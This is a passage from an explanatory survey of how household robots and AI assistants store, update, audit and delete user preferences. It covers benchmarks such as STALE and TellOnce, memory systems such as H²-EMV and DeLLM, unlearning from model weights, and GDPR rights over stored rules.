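The model then lost the cause in seven of the eight runs. This happened within three nights in three runs and between nights 17 and 28 in the other four. In the run with the best predictions, the model dropped the idea of illness after seeing the resident in the office once. In the same update, it recorded that the glass was on the nightstand without linking this to illness. The nightly update showed the model only that day's sightings and its own notes, so it couldn't compare one visit to the office with earlier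 evidence. In Zhang and colleagues' work on software agents, lessons also lost their conditions when a model kept rewriting them.

Some of this forgetting is reasonable. A model updating its notes should remove "Tomas is unwell" once Tomas recovers. But it needs to keep the rule "When Tomas is unwell, his laptop is in the bedroom," which stays true while he is healthy. A prompt for updating notes could ask for current states and lasting rules separately, though Wang and Srivastava didn't test such a prompt.

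Their robot also had an easier job than a real one because it recognized every object perfectly, the only change was an illness, and the same resident fell ill both times. The researchers used one language model, with its reasoning mode turned off. The robot's memories held sightings rather than corrections. A robot can see a laptop in the bedroom without anyone mentioning it, but it learns a preference mostly when someone tells it, so a record of corrections will have more gaps. But a person who corrects a robot can also give the reason, as in "I'm ill, so leave it on the desk," and these robots got a reason only when the researchers supplied one.

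### Rules about what to remember

The sightings in Wang and Srivastava's tests took up less than 75 kilobytes a day, or about 27 megabytes a year, so the robot didn't need to delete them to save space. A real robot also records images, speech and its own movements. In *Learning to Forget*, Bärmann, Plewnia and colleagues (2026) argue that such a robot has to forget selectively, and that its user should influence what it forgets. Their system, H²-EMV, runs on ARMAR-7, a humanoid robot in Karlsruhe, and answers questions about the robot's past, such as where it put someone's keys.

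H²-EMV stores the past as a tree. Single observations are at the bottom, and a language model groups them into events, goals and longer summaries above. Each entry gets an expiry time when the software creates it:

expiry = end of the event + Δt · γ

Δt is the default lifetime for that level, such as 15 minutes for an observation or a day for a goal. γ is 1 up to the level of goals and doubles with each level above, so broad summaries last longer than details.

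When an entry expires, a language model reads it with the summary above it and a list of rules about what matters, then gives it a relevance score, α. The software adds α · Δt to the expiry time. If Δt is one day and the robot finished loading the dishwasher at ten on Monday, that goal expires at ten on Tuesday. The software then forgets the goal if the score is 0, keeps it until Friday if the score is 3, and keeps it forever if the score is "inf". The prompt tells the model to forget anything that no rule protects. The software replaces a forgotten entry with a placeholder, so the robot can tell that something happened then but not what.

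If the robot forgets something and the user says it mattered, a language model rewrites the robot's list of rules. In one printed example, the list already had a rule about which arm the robot uses to unload the dishwasher, and the user asked the robot to remember what it loads. The model correctly merged the two into one rule with separate instructions for loading and unloading. But another rule on the same list covers both requests for a red plate and sightings of medicine, which are unrelated. The model rewrites the whole list after each complaint, so rules can change unintentionally over time, and Bärmann and colleagues warn that it may invent or delete rules. They add that a person can read the list and fix it.

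To test the system, the researchers asked the robot about an event after its details had expired, told it to always remember such things, and later asked about a similar event. Accuracy rose by 70% between the two questions, and the robot's memory was 45% smaller than that of an earlier system that forgets nothing. Both figures come from short simulated histories, and the underlying scores make them less impressive.

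| Short simulated histories | First question correct | Second question correct | Entries in the final tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| H²-EMV | 20% | 34% | 52 |
| H²-EMV without learning from feedback | 20% | 14% | 44 |
| Nothing forgotten, tree built as events happen | 48% | 28% | 132 |
| Nothing forgotten, tree built when someone asks | 58% | 44% | 95 |
| Nothing forgotten, plain list without a tree | 54% | 58% | no tree |

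The 70% is the relative rise from 20% to 34%. The comparison with the version that doesn't learn is good evidence that the feedback helped. But the system with the larger memory still answered more of the second questions correctly, and the plain list did best. Even after the feedback, H²-EMV had forgotten all the relevant details in 64% of cases by the second question. With histories five times as long, it answered 20% of the second questions correctly and the plain list 72%, though answering from the list took 3.6 times as many tokens.

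On recordings of the real robot, H²-EMV's fully correct answers rose from 12% to 20% (from 6 to 10 out of 50), and its answers that were at least partly correct rose from 24% to 48%. A system that forgot nothing and built its tree when someone asked a question got 44% of the second questions fully correct.

Bärmann and colleagues then ran H²-EMV live on ARMAR-7 for several weeks. New events reached the memory in 47 seconds on average and 7.2 minutes at worst. Most of the forgetting happened at night. The team reports example conversations from this period rather than an accuracy score. In one, a user asked which people the robot had met, and it could recall only "at least one human". The user said this would have been important, and the software recorded that the robot should remember the people it meets. On a later occasion, the robot correctly named Leonard, the kitchen and the date.

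Rules failed in two ways on the recordings. One rule was too narrow to cover the second question. Another was correct, but the model that scored relevance failed to match it to the action it described, so the rule gave no protection.

H²-EMV would have trouble with a routine that stops and later resumes, such as one for when someone is ill. Unless a rule protected those details, the robot would forget within days where things went during a first illness, before anyone knew they would matter again. The user could complain only after the robot failed during a second illness, so the new rule would first help in a third.

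### Changes that nobody announces

People often mention a change without connecting it to what they said before. *STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of someone who tells a chat assistant that they cycle to work every day and, months later, that they broke a leg playing basketball. The second remark doesn't contradict the first, but the assistant should not suggest cycling when it plans this week's commute.

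Their benchmark has 400 such scenarios. In half of them, both remarks concern the same fact, as when someone who has said they live in Seattle later mentions setting up utilities in a new Portland apartment. In the other half, a change in one fact affects another, as with the leg and the bike. A language model wrote the scenarios, and human experts reviewed and edited them. Chao and colleagues placed the two remarks in a long chat history and asked three questions about each pair. The first is directly about whether the old fact still holds. The second assumes that it does, such as a request for a bike maintenance plan. The third mentions neither remark but depends on the new situation, such as a request to plan the commute.

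In the table, each pair of figures gives the score for changes to the same fact, then for changes that affect a different one.

| Correct answers (%) | Direct question | Assumes the old fact | Depends on the new situation | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 92 / 69 | 30 / 14 | 71 / 55 | 55.2 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76 / 42 | 4 / 3.5 | 39 / 23 | 31.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 35 / 9 | 2 / 2 | 29 / 17 | 15.7 |
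| GPT-4o mini | 30 / 9.5 | 0 / 0 | 11 / 1.5 | 8.7 |
| GPT-4o mini with CUPMEM | 91 / 89 | 78 / 75 | 32 / 43 | 68.0 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro was the best of the existing models, and newer ones would probably score higher. It usually identified outdated facts when asked about them, but it mostly went along with requests that relied on them. Robots will get many such requests. For example, "Put my helmet by the door" implies that the user is about to cycle, and a robot that simply fetches the helmet has failed to take the user's broken leg into account.

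A memory system can fail even when it finds the new remark. LightMem, a memory system for software agents, retrieved the new remark for 77.5% of the questions that named the old fact, but still failed 99% of the ones that assumed the old fact was true. When it stored the new remark, it found the old entry in 60.5% of cases but classified only 3.3% of those entries as needing an update, so it rarely resolved the conflict.

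Checking for contradictory wording can miss most conflicts between memories. In *When Personal Memory Has No Single Answer* (2026), a study of software agents, a detector based on wording found only 18% of the sets of memories that contained a conflict. "I broke my leg" and "I cycle to work" have no opposing words, so finding the conflict requires knowing that a person with a broken leg can't cycle.

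CUPMEM, a prototype by Chao and colleagues, uses a language model to make that connection when the new remark arrives. It first looks for old entries about the same subject, then for entries in areas the change might affect. After an injury, for example, it checks entries about the user's activities. For each old entry, the model decides whether to keep it, mark it as outdated, replace it or mark the current situation as unknown. When the assistant later answers a request, it treats outdated entries as information about the past and doesn't fall back on an old default where the current situation is unknown.

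CUPMEM raised the overall score of GPT-4o mini, a weak model, from 8.7% to 68.0%. Most of the gain came from direct questions and from requests that assumed the old fact. On requests that depended on the new situation, which most resemble a robot's work, GPT-4o mini with CUPMEM scored 32% and 43%, well below Gemini without it. The assistant had become more reliable at rejecting outdated statements than at planning around the change.

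Some of the benchmark's answers are also debatable. In one scenario, a user who lives in Portland later finds a scorpion in their boot during dry heat. The benchmark's answer is that they have moved away, but they might be on vacation. The broken leg scenario has a similar problem, because the leg will heal and the user will probably cycle to work again, so the old entry may well be right again by the summer.

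A robot should therefore mark such an entry as inactive instead of deleting it. *PACMI* (2026), a study of software agents, likewise lets an agent use an outdated memory to answer a question about the past, and counts a mistake only if the agent presents the memory as current. *Fortunate Recall* (2026) tests chat memories with separate labels for facts replaced by newer ones, facts with an expiry date and facts that the user has taken back. The first label fits the new job and the second fits the day off, but the flu needs a condition that can switch the same entry off and on again.

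CUPMEM's "unknown" mark would also help a robot decide when to ask. If the user mentions a broken leg, the robot can stop putting the helmet by the door without concluding that the user has given up cycling. In the laptop example, it could ask on Tuesday, "Is that just for today?" If the user answers, "Until I'm over this flu," the robot can store that reason with the new rule and bring back the old rule when the user recovers.

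## Inspecting, correcting and deleting what the robot has stored

Even a robot that asks sensible questions will store some wrong rules. If the rules are in plain text, someone in the house can find and fix them without an engineer.

PHILIA, Astribot's household system, keeps its memory in text for this reason. According to *A Glimpse into Long-term Physical Coexistence with Intelligent Robots*, the memory comes from OpenClaw, an assistant program that PHILIA extends to robots. PHILIA stores lasting facts, preferences and standing instructions in curated Markdown files, and each day's events in separate dated notes. When a request arrives, the assistant searches these files by meaning and reads only the passages it needs.

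Stored text can't move the robot directly. The assistant uses a preference such as "sugar-free drinks" to plan, then sends a structured request to a gateway, software that lists what a particular robot can do and passes requests to it. Before sending the request, PHILIA checks that the user has permission, that the user has confirmed the action if necessary, and that the robot is ready, for example that it has worked out its location. Each robot can carry out only one moving task at a time. These checks help protect people from unsafe movements, but they don't test whether a stored rule is right, so the robot could still serve ham to a vegetarian.

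The Astribot team tested PHILIA's routing of requests on 483 sentences in Chinese and English. The larger language models picked the right robot skill 89% to 94% of the time. The team showed the memory only in a demonstration, where PHILIA used a man's earlier remark that he usually has a sandwich and an espresso for breakfast. The team does not report how often PHILIA stores or finds a preference correctly.

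### Why reading the file is not enough

A user who has read a rule still doesn't know what the robot will do, because the robot's memory search may never find that rule. On LongMemEval, a test of long-term memory for chat assistants, *Causal Memory Policy* (2026) reports that 54% of the memories needed for an answer were never retrieved. A memory that isn't retrieved still appears on the screen where users review what the assistant has stored, so they have no reason to suspect a problem.

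The planner may also fail to apply a rule it has received, or the robot may apply the rule to the wrong object because it misidentifies what its cameras show. TidyBot's classifier could match "white socks" to anything white. Wu and colleagues found that its most common mistake was naming an object in the background instead of the one in front of the robot. A sock near a toy could therefore end up in the toy box even if every rule in the file was correct.

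*From Momentary Emotion Inference to Sustained Emotion Support* (2026), a study of a software companion, suggests linking each reply to the memories behind it and showing what the user said separately from what the system inferred. A robot could do the same after each task. The links would show the user when the search had missed a rule, but not when the planner had received a rule and ignored it.

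### TellOnce

In *TellOnce*, Zhou, Guo and colleagues (2026) studied rules that agents receive and then break. They tested coding agents (language models that write and edit software) rather than robots. They took 19 tasks from one person's work with such agents and used 29 checks for habits the person had complained about, such as leaving debug files behind. Averaged over six models, the agents passed 31.6% of the checks with no stored preferences and 42.5% with Mem0, a general memory system. With the relevant rules in the prompt, they passed 54.0% and so still failed nearly half the checks. When the rules also had explicit criteria and software checked the work against them, the agents passed 70.1%.

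TellOnce turns corrections made in ordinary conversation into lasting rules. A language model first checks the user's message alone for signs of a correction. If it finds one, it reads the recent conversation to work out what the user meant. The requirement must still come from the user's own words, which TellOnce quotes exactly and keeps with the rule. TellOnce stores nothing if the scope remains unclear or the request is temporary, as in "For this refactor only, add no dependencies." But "In this project, do not add new dependencies" becomes a rule for that project, even if the user says it only once.

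Each rule has its own scope, conditions and exceptions. The model compares a new correction with the existing rules and may revise or replace one instead of adding another. It can remove a requirement only if the user explicitly takes it back. For example, "Be detailed this time" leaves a preference for short answers in place, while "from now on, be more detailed" changes it. Every change needs a quotation to support it, so the model is less likely to drop a condition while tidying the rules.

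Zhou and colleagues tested these decisions on 192 instructions. TellOnce rejected all 48 that applied only to the current task and held back all 24 that didn't make clear when they applied. It admitted 113 of the 120 lasting ones, but only 105 kept their full meaning, according to two model judges. About one lasting instruction in eight was lost or distorted, so users have good reason to read what the system has written. In a test with 16 real corrections, TellOnce chose the right kind of update 15 times, and in 13 of those it also chose the right rule to change.

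TellOnce then tries to turn each rule into an automatic check. Ordinary code can check a few simple rules, such as a word limit, but most need a language model to compare the agent's work with written criteria. Before TellOnce uses a check, a language model writes three to nine test cases with expected results, and a separate call to the model labels the cases without seeing those results. The labels must match the expected results, and the check must get every case right. A clear rule that fails this process stays in the prompt as advice, while an ambiguous one stays inactive. In a separate test of 31 rules, TellOnce correctly wrote no checks for the 19 that were impossible to check from what the software could observe. Eight of the other 12 got a check that passed all its test cases.

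In the main experiments, simulated users corrected the agents during a set of learning tasks. Zhou and colleagues then froze the memories and gave the agents new tasks with no further corrections. ClawArena consists of office-style scenarios with changing files, and MemoryArena tasks involve planning group travel. The table shows how often an answer broke at least one of the user's preferences, so lower is better. PGMem was the best of the competing memory systems.

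| Answers that broke a preference | No memory | PGMem | All TellOnce rules as text | Relevant rules as text | Full TellOnce |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ClawArena, GPT-5.6 Luna | 99.8% | 73.6% | 54.6% | 49.8% | 34.7% |
| ClawArena, GPT-5.6 Sol | 100.0% | 81.5% | 58.7% | 55.5% | 39.2% |
| ClawArena, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 98.8% | 88.1% | 86.3% | 84.7% | 68.8% |
| MemoryArena, GPT-5.6 Luna | 56.5% | 36.5% | 16.8% | 14.3% | 13.6% |
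| MemoryArena, GPT-5.6 Sol | 56.2% | 15.6% | 16.9% | 14.1% | 12.6% |
| MemoryArena, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 37.8% | 32.7% | 18.2% | 17.2% | 14.5% |

On the travel tasks, well-written rules accounted for most of the improvement and the checks added little. On ClawArena, the checks cut violations by another 15 or 16 percentage points. The agents did the tasks about as well as before. Even with the checks, they broke a preference in at least a third of their ClawArena answers. The same model, GPT-6 Luna, played the user, ran the checks and scored the results, so any violation it tends to overlook would be missing from the scores too.

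The share of applicable rules that TellOnce selected for a task also fell as the store grew, from 93.3% with 47 rules to 80.0% with 497.

### Which household rules a robot could check

A coding agent's work is already text, while a robot has to perceive most of what a check would need.

| Standing rule | What a check needs to know |
|---|---|
| Open the curtains at seven on workdays | The time and the calendar |
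| Follow Anna's diet when Anna asks for food | Who is speaking |
| Wash wooden-handled utensils by hand | What the handle is made of |
| Fetch the good glasses when guests come | Whether the people in the room are guests |

Ordinary code can check the first rule. The others depend on recognizing a voice, a material or a social situation, and a check that relies on the same camera as the planner will probably repeat the planner's mistake. If the vision model classifies a wooden handle as plastic, the planner will put the knife in the dishwasher and the check will allow it.

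TellOnce's checks can return "unknown" when the evidence is insufficient, and that result never counts as following the rule. A robot needs this option more than a coding agent does. If a check returns "unknown" before an action, TellOnce issues a reminder and lets the agent continue. That is reasonable when someone can restore a file, but a robot about to put an old wooden bowl in the dishwasher should ask first, because the damage could be permanent.

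### An audit of one rule

Checks can't show that a rule was wrong from the start, so someone has to examine the rule itself. Suppose a user called Anna looks through her robot's file and reads, "Do not enter the study." The same procedure would work for most written rules.

Anna first looks up where the rule came from. Its entry links to a Tuesday morning when the robot came in to collect cups and she said, "Not in here, I'm on a call." She meant that call, or perhaps calls in general. Looking this up takes seconds because the software kept her words. Without them, she would have to guess whether she or a housemate had once had a good reason for the rule.

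Next, the user needs to know what the rule changes. Software can run the planner on recent requests with and without the rule, and list the plans that differ. It should include some new requests too, because people stop asking for things the robot won't do. In this case, the rule came from a remark about a phone call, and nobody had connected it with the dying plant on the windowsill. The list shows that the robot has been skipping the plant and leaving cups in the study.

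Anna then writes test cases, some where the robot should stay out and some where it should go in. She also drafts two replacements for the rule: "Stay out of the study while someone is on a call" and "Stay out of the study while the door is shut."

| Situation | What Anna wants | Stored rule | "On a call" | "Door is shut" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna is talking on a call, door shut | Stay out | Stays out | Stays out | Stays out |
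| Anna is on a call but only listening, door shut | Stay out | Stays out | Goes in | Stays out |
| Anna is reading, door open | Go in | Stays out | Goes in | Goes in |
| Study empty, door open | Go in | Stays out | Goes in | Goes in |
| Study empty, door shut | Go in | Stays out | Goes in | Stays out |

The first replacement is closer to what Anna meant, but the robot can't tell that she is on a call when she is listening through headphones. A test that only describes the situation to the planner in words misses this, so at least some of the tests have to use the real robot in the real room. The second replacement fails only when someone leaves the door of an empty study shut, and then the cups stay where they are a little longer. Anna chooses the second, saves it with a note explaining why, and reruns all the tests, along with a few for other rules that mention the study.

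One pass per test isn't much evidence, because a language model can answer the same request differently on different days. If a rule passes *n* independent runs without a failure, the 95% upper limit on its failure rate is

1 − 0.05^(1/n)

Five runs without a failure are consistent, at 95% confidence, with a failure rate as high as 45%. Lowering that upper limit to 5% takes 59 runs without a failure. The planner can complete that many text-only runs overnight, but the robot can complete only a few physical ones, so the evidence for the part of the rule that depends on the cameras will always be weaker.

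### Deleting a rule and what came from it

Suppose Anna has told the robot, "I'm pregnant, so no soft cheese or raw fish," and later wants to remove all trace of having mentioned it. CarryOn's planner can delete an entry on request, but the information may be in several entries. The conversation log contains her sentence, the rule store lists the foods, and a weekly summary might record that she has stopped drinking wine. If she deleted only one of these, anyone who read the others could work out what she had removed.

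Stored information is harder to inspect, correct and delete when a robot has several layers of memory. *Factored Reasoning with Inner Speech and Persistent Memory for Evidence-Grounded Human–Robot Interaction* (Belcamino, Kilina and colleagues, 2026) describes an assistive robot that keeps recent conversations in one store. When that store is full, software summarizes the oldest conversations and merges them into a compact core memory. When the core is full, the software moves some of its content to an archive. The same remark can therefore appear in several places, worded differently. In PHILIA, a user who deletes a preference from the curated file would also have to find it in the dated notes.

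*Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Mind* (Ohrimenko, 2026) shows that chat assistants handle deletion badly. Copilot removed a fact from its list of saved memories and told the user it wouldn't retain the fact, then referred to it again because it was still in the chat history. In Gemini, deleting the user's message left the assistant's replies, which revealed the same information.

Ohrimenko's solution, DeLLM, records which earlier messages the model had in front of it each time it wrote something. If *m* is the message to delete, the full set to remove is

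Dep(m) = {m} ∪ Dep(m′) for every m′ that the model wrote with m in its context

The definition refers to itself, so the software follows the links from Anna's sentence to the rule, from the rule to the summary, and so on until no links remain. If a summary also draws on other sources, a model can write a new one from the remaining sources. This requires the raw records, so a system that stores only summaries can't delete precisely.

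In one test, 100 invented people each gave an assistant ten facts and then asked it to remove one. An assistant that was told to forget the fact but kept the conversation could still answer 96% to 98.5% of the questions about the removed facts. DeLLM answered 2.5%, close to the 1% to 1.7% for an assistant with no memory, and still answered all the questions about the other facts. Deleting every message that resembled the request could match DeLLM's forgetting only by removing so much that accuracy on the other facts fell to 25.8%.

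DeLLM works partly because it shows the model at most five earlier messages at a time. CarryOn shows its planner every user's file on every request, so by this strict definition everything the planner writes afterwards depends on every entry, and deleting an entry would mean deleting nearly everything written after it. Clustering in MEMO, which condenses many people's corrections into one list, would create similar dependencies. DeLLM also doesn't connect one user message with another, so if Anna later asked the robot to move a box containing a cot, that request would survive the deletion.

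The deletion test in *How Should a Home Robot Update Its Memories When Human Routines Change?* avoided these problems because the software dropped each sighting before the model could write a note about it, whereas a real user asks for deletion after the model has written the note.

### Corrections that have reached the weights

Deletion is hardest when the corrections have been used to train a network. Pathak and Krishna (2026), in *Who Taught the Robot That?*, studied this in simulation, with a robot that carries objects past a wall and an arm that puts them on a shelf. Scripted users took turns correcting each robot, which was retrained after each turn. Because the users were programs, the researchers could rerun the whole experiment without one of them to see what the robot would have been like if that user had never corrected it.

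Deleting the person's data and retraining once on the rest did not reproduce that robot, because it lost the order in which the robot had learned. Repeating the remaining sessions in their original order did, to within the random variation between training runs, but only if users had corrected the robot by taking over completely. Some users instead nudged the robot, so that the recorded action was a mixture:

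a = (1 − α) · a_robot + α · a_user

When α is 0.3, 70% of each recorded correction is the robot's own action, which earlier users had shaped. One person's habits therefore get into everyone else's corrections, and no method the researchers tried fully removed them. OLAF's corrections are also mixed, because they add a small movement to what the robot did, so OLAF would probably have the same problem if several people corrected the robot in turn.

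Leaving a user out of later rounds didn't fully remove that user's influence either. One user had taught the robot to prefer a particular gap in the wall. After eight more rounds with users who all preferred the other gap, the robot still chose the first one 10 percentage points more often than a robot that had never been corrected by that user. The old corrections were still in the training data. When the researchers deleted them, the difference fell to 1 point.

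The effects in this study are small compared with the random variation, and the networks are tiny, but the practical advice is sound. A maker that might have to remove a user's influence needs a log of the order of training, and then has to delete the log too, because it contains that user's corrections. Even with the log, the maker can't reliably tell who taught the robot what. With six users, replaying the training without each one in turn ranked their influence no better than counting their corrections.

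### Legal rights in the EU

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people rights over any information that relates to them and could identify them, including a line such as "Anna: no soft cheese". Article 15 lets Anna ask an organization whether it is using data about her and get a copy, with an explanation of why it has the data, who receives it and how long it plans to keep it. Article 16 lets her have inaccurate data corrected and incomplete data completed, which could cover a rule that is missing its condition. Article 17 lets her have data erased in certain cases, for example if it is no longer needed, or if she withdraws her consent and the organization has no other legal basis for keeping it. Exceptions include data that the organization needs for a legal claim. The organization normally has one month to respond to a request, or up to three if the request is complex.

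These duties fall mainly on the controller, meaning whoever decides why and how to use the data. The regulation exempts purely personal or household activities, so Anna's housemate doesn't have to answer a formal request about the robot in their kitchen. The exemption doesn't cover companies that supply the means for such activities. A maker that collects the rules on its own servers, or trains its models on corrections, would generally have to respond, even if it is based outside the EU, as long as it sells robots to people there. If the file never leaves the robot and the maker can't read it, the maker may have nothing to disclose or erase, and Anna has to rely on the robot's own controls. In a care home, the controller would usually be the home, possibly together with the maker.

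Anna's pregnancy and a remark about having flu are also health data, which the GDPR protects more strictly. The regulation has no specific provision on the weights of a trained network, so the outcome of a request to erase a correction from them would depend on whether they still contain information about an identifiable person.

*On the Regulatory Potential of User Interfaces for AI Agent Governance* (2025) proposes requiring software agents to have a memory that users can inspect and edit. It also proposes regulating how many clicks it takes to reach that memory, so that companies can't hide the option in a settings menu.

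### What users and makers have tried

There is little research on people reviewing or editing a household robot's stored rules. The closest study, *Interpreting Context-Aware Human Preferences for Multi-Objective Robot Navigation* (2026), had 24 people describe how a robot should move around them, including its speed and how much distance it should keep. Language models turned the descriptions into rules with explanations, which the participants then judged. The robot didn't act on the rules during the study, so participants could judge only the wording.

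In the user study for *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior*, people typed corrections, watched a simulated robot's behavior change, and rated, among other things, whether it had wrongly changed parts of the task they wanted to keep. Every audit should include that question. However, the participants had no stored rule to read or edit.

Other studies suggest that showing people the memory won't satisfy them unless they can also change it. In *Privacy Perceptions in Robot-Assisted Well-Being Coaching* (2025), when people had no control over their data, a robot's explanation of what it collected made no meaningful difference to how appropriate they found its handling of their privacy. Having control made a large difference. The study's design couldn't fully separate these effects, and people tell a coaching robot more intimate things than they tell one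 that loads the dishwasher. *What should AI forget?* (2026), which reviews work on AI memory in general, notes that users often misunderstand what deletion does. A button labeled "Forget" should therefore show what it will remove and what will remain. *EgoAsk* recommends that household robots let people inspect, update, delete and restrict what they have taught the robot, and tell them where it is stored.

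Makers of home robots have published little about how owners can inspect, correct or delete what a robot has stored. Sunday's customers can change their laundry settings in an app, but only by choosing among options the company set up in advance. *NEO Home Robot Order Today*, from the American company 1X, advertises a memory for the humanoid NEO and describes an app for managing the robot's chores, communicating through it remotely and monitoring it. The Robot Report adds that 1X has promised zones that the robot won't enter and the option to blur people's faces. None of these features would let an owner read or remove a stored preference.

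1X lets owners opt out of having their data used to improve NEO, according to TechRadar's *Neo robot sounds like the answer to our home chore prayers*. An expert quoted in the article warns that once a company has trained a model on someone's sensitive data, undoing it completely is "virtually impossible". Pathak and Krishna's results are a little more hopeful, but only if the maker has kept the right log. For most owners, opting out before training will be more effective than requesting deletion afterwards.
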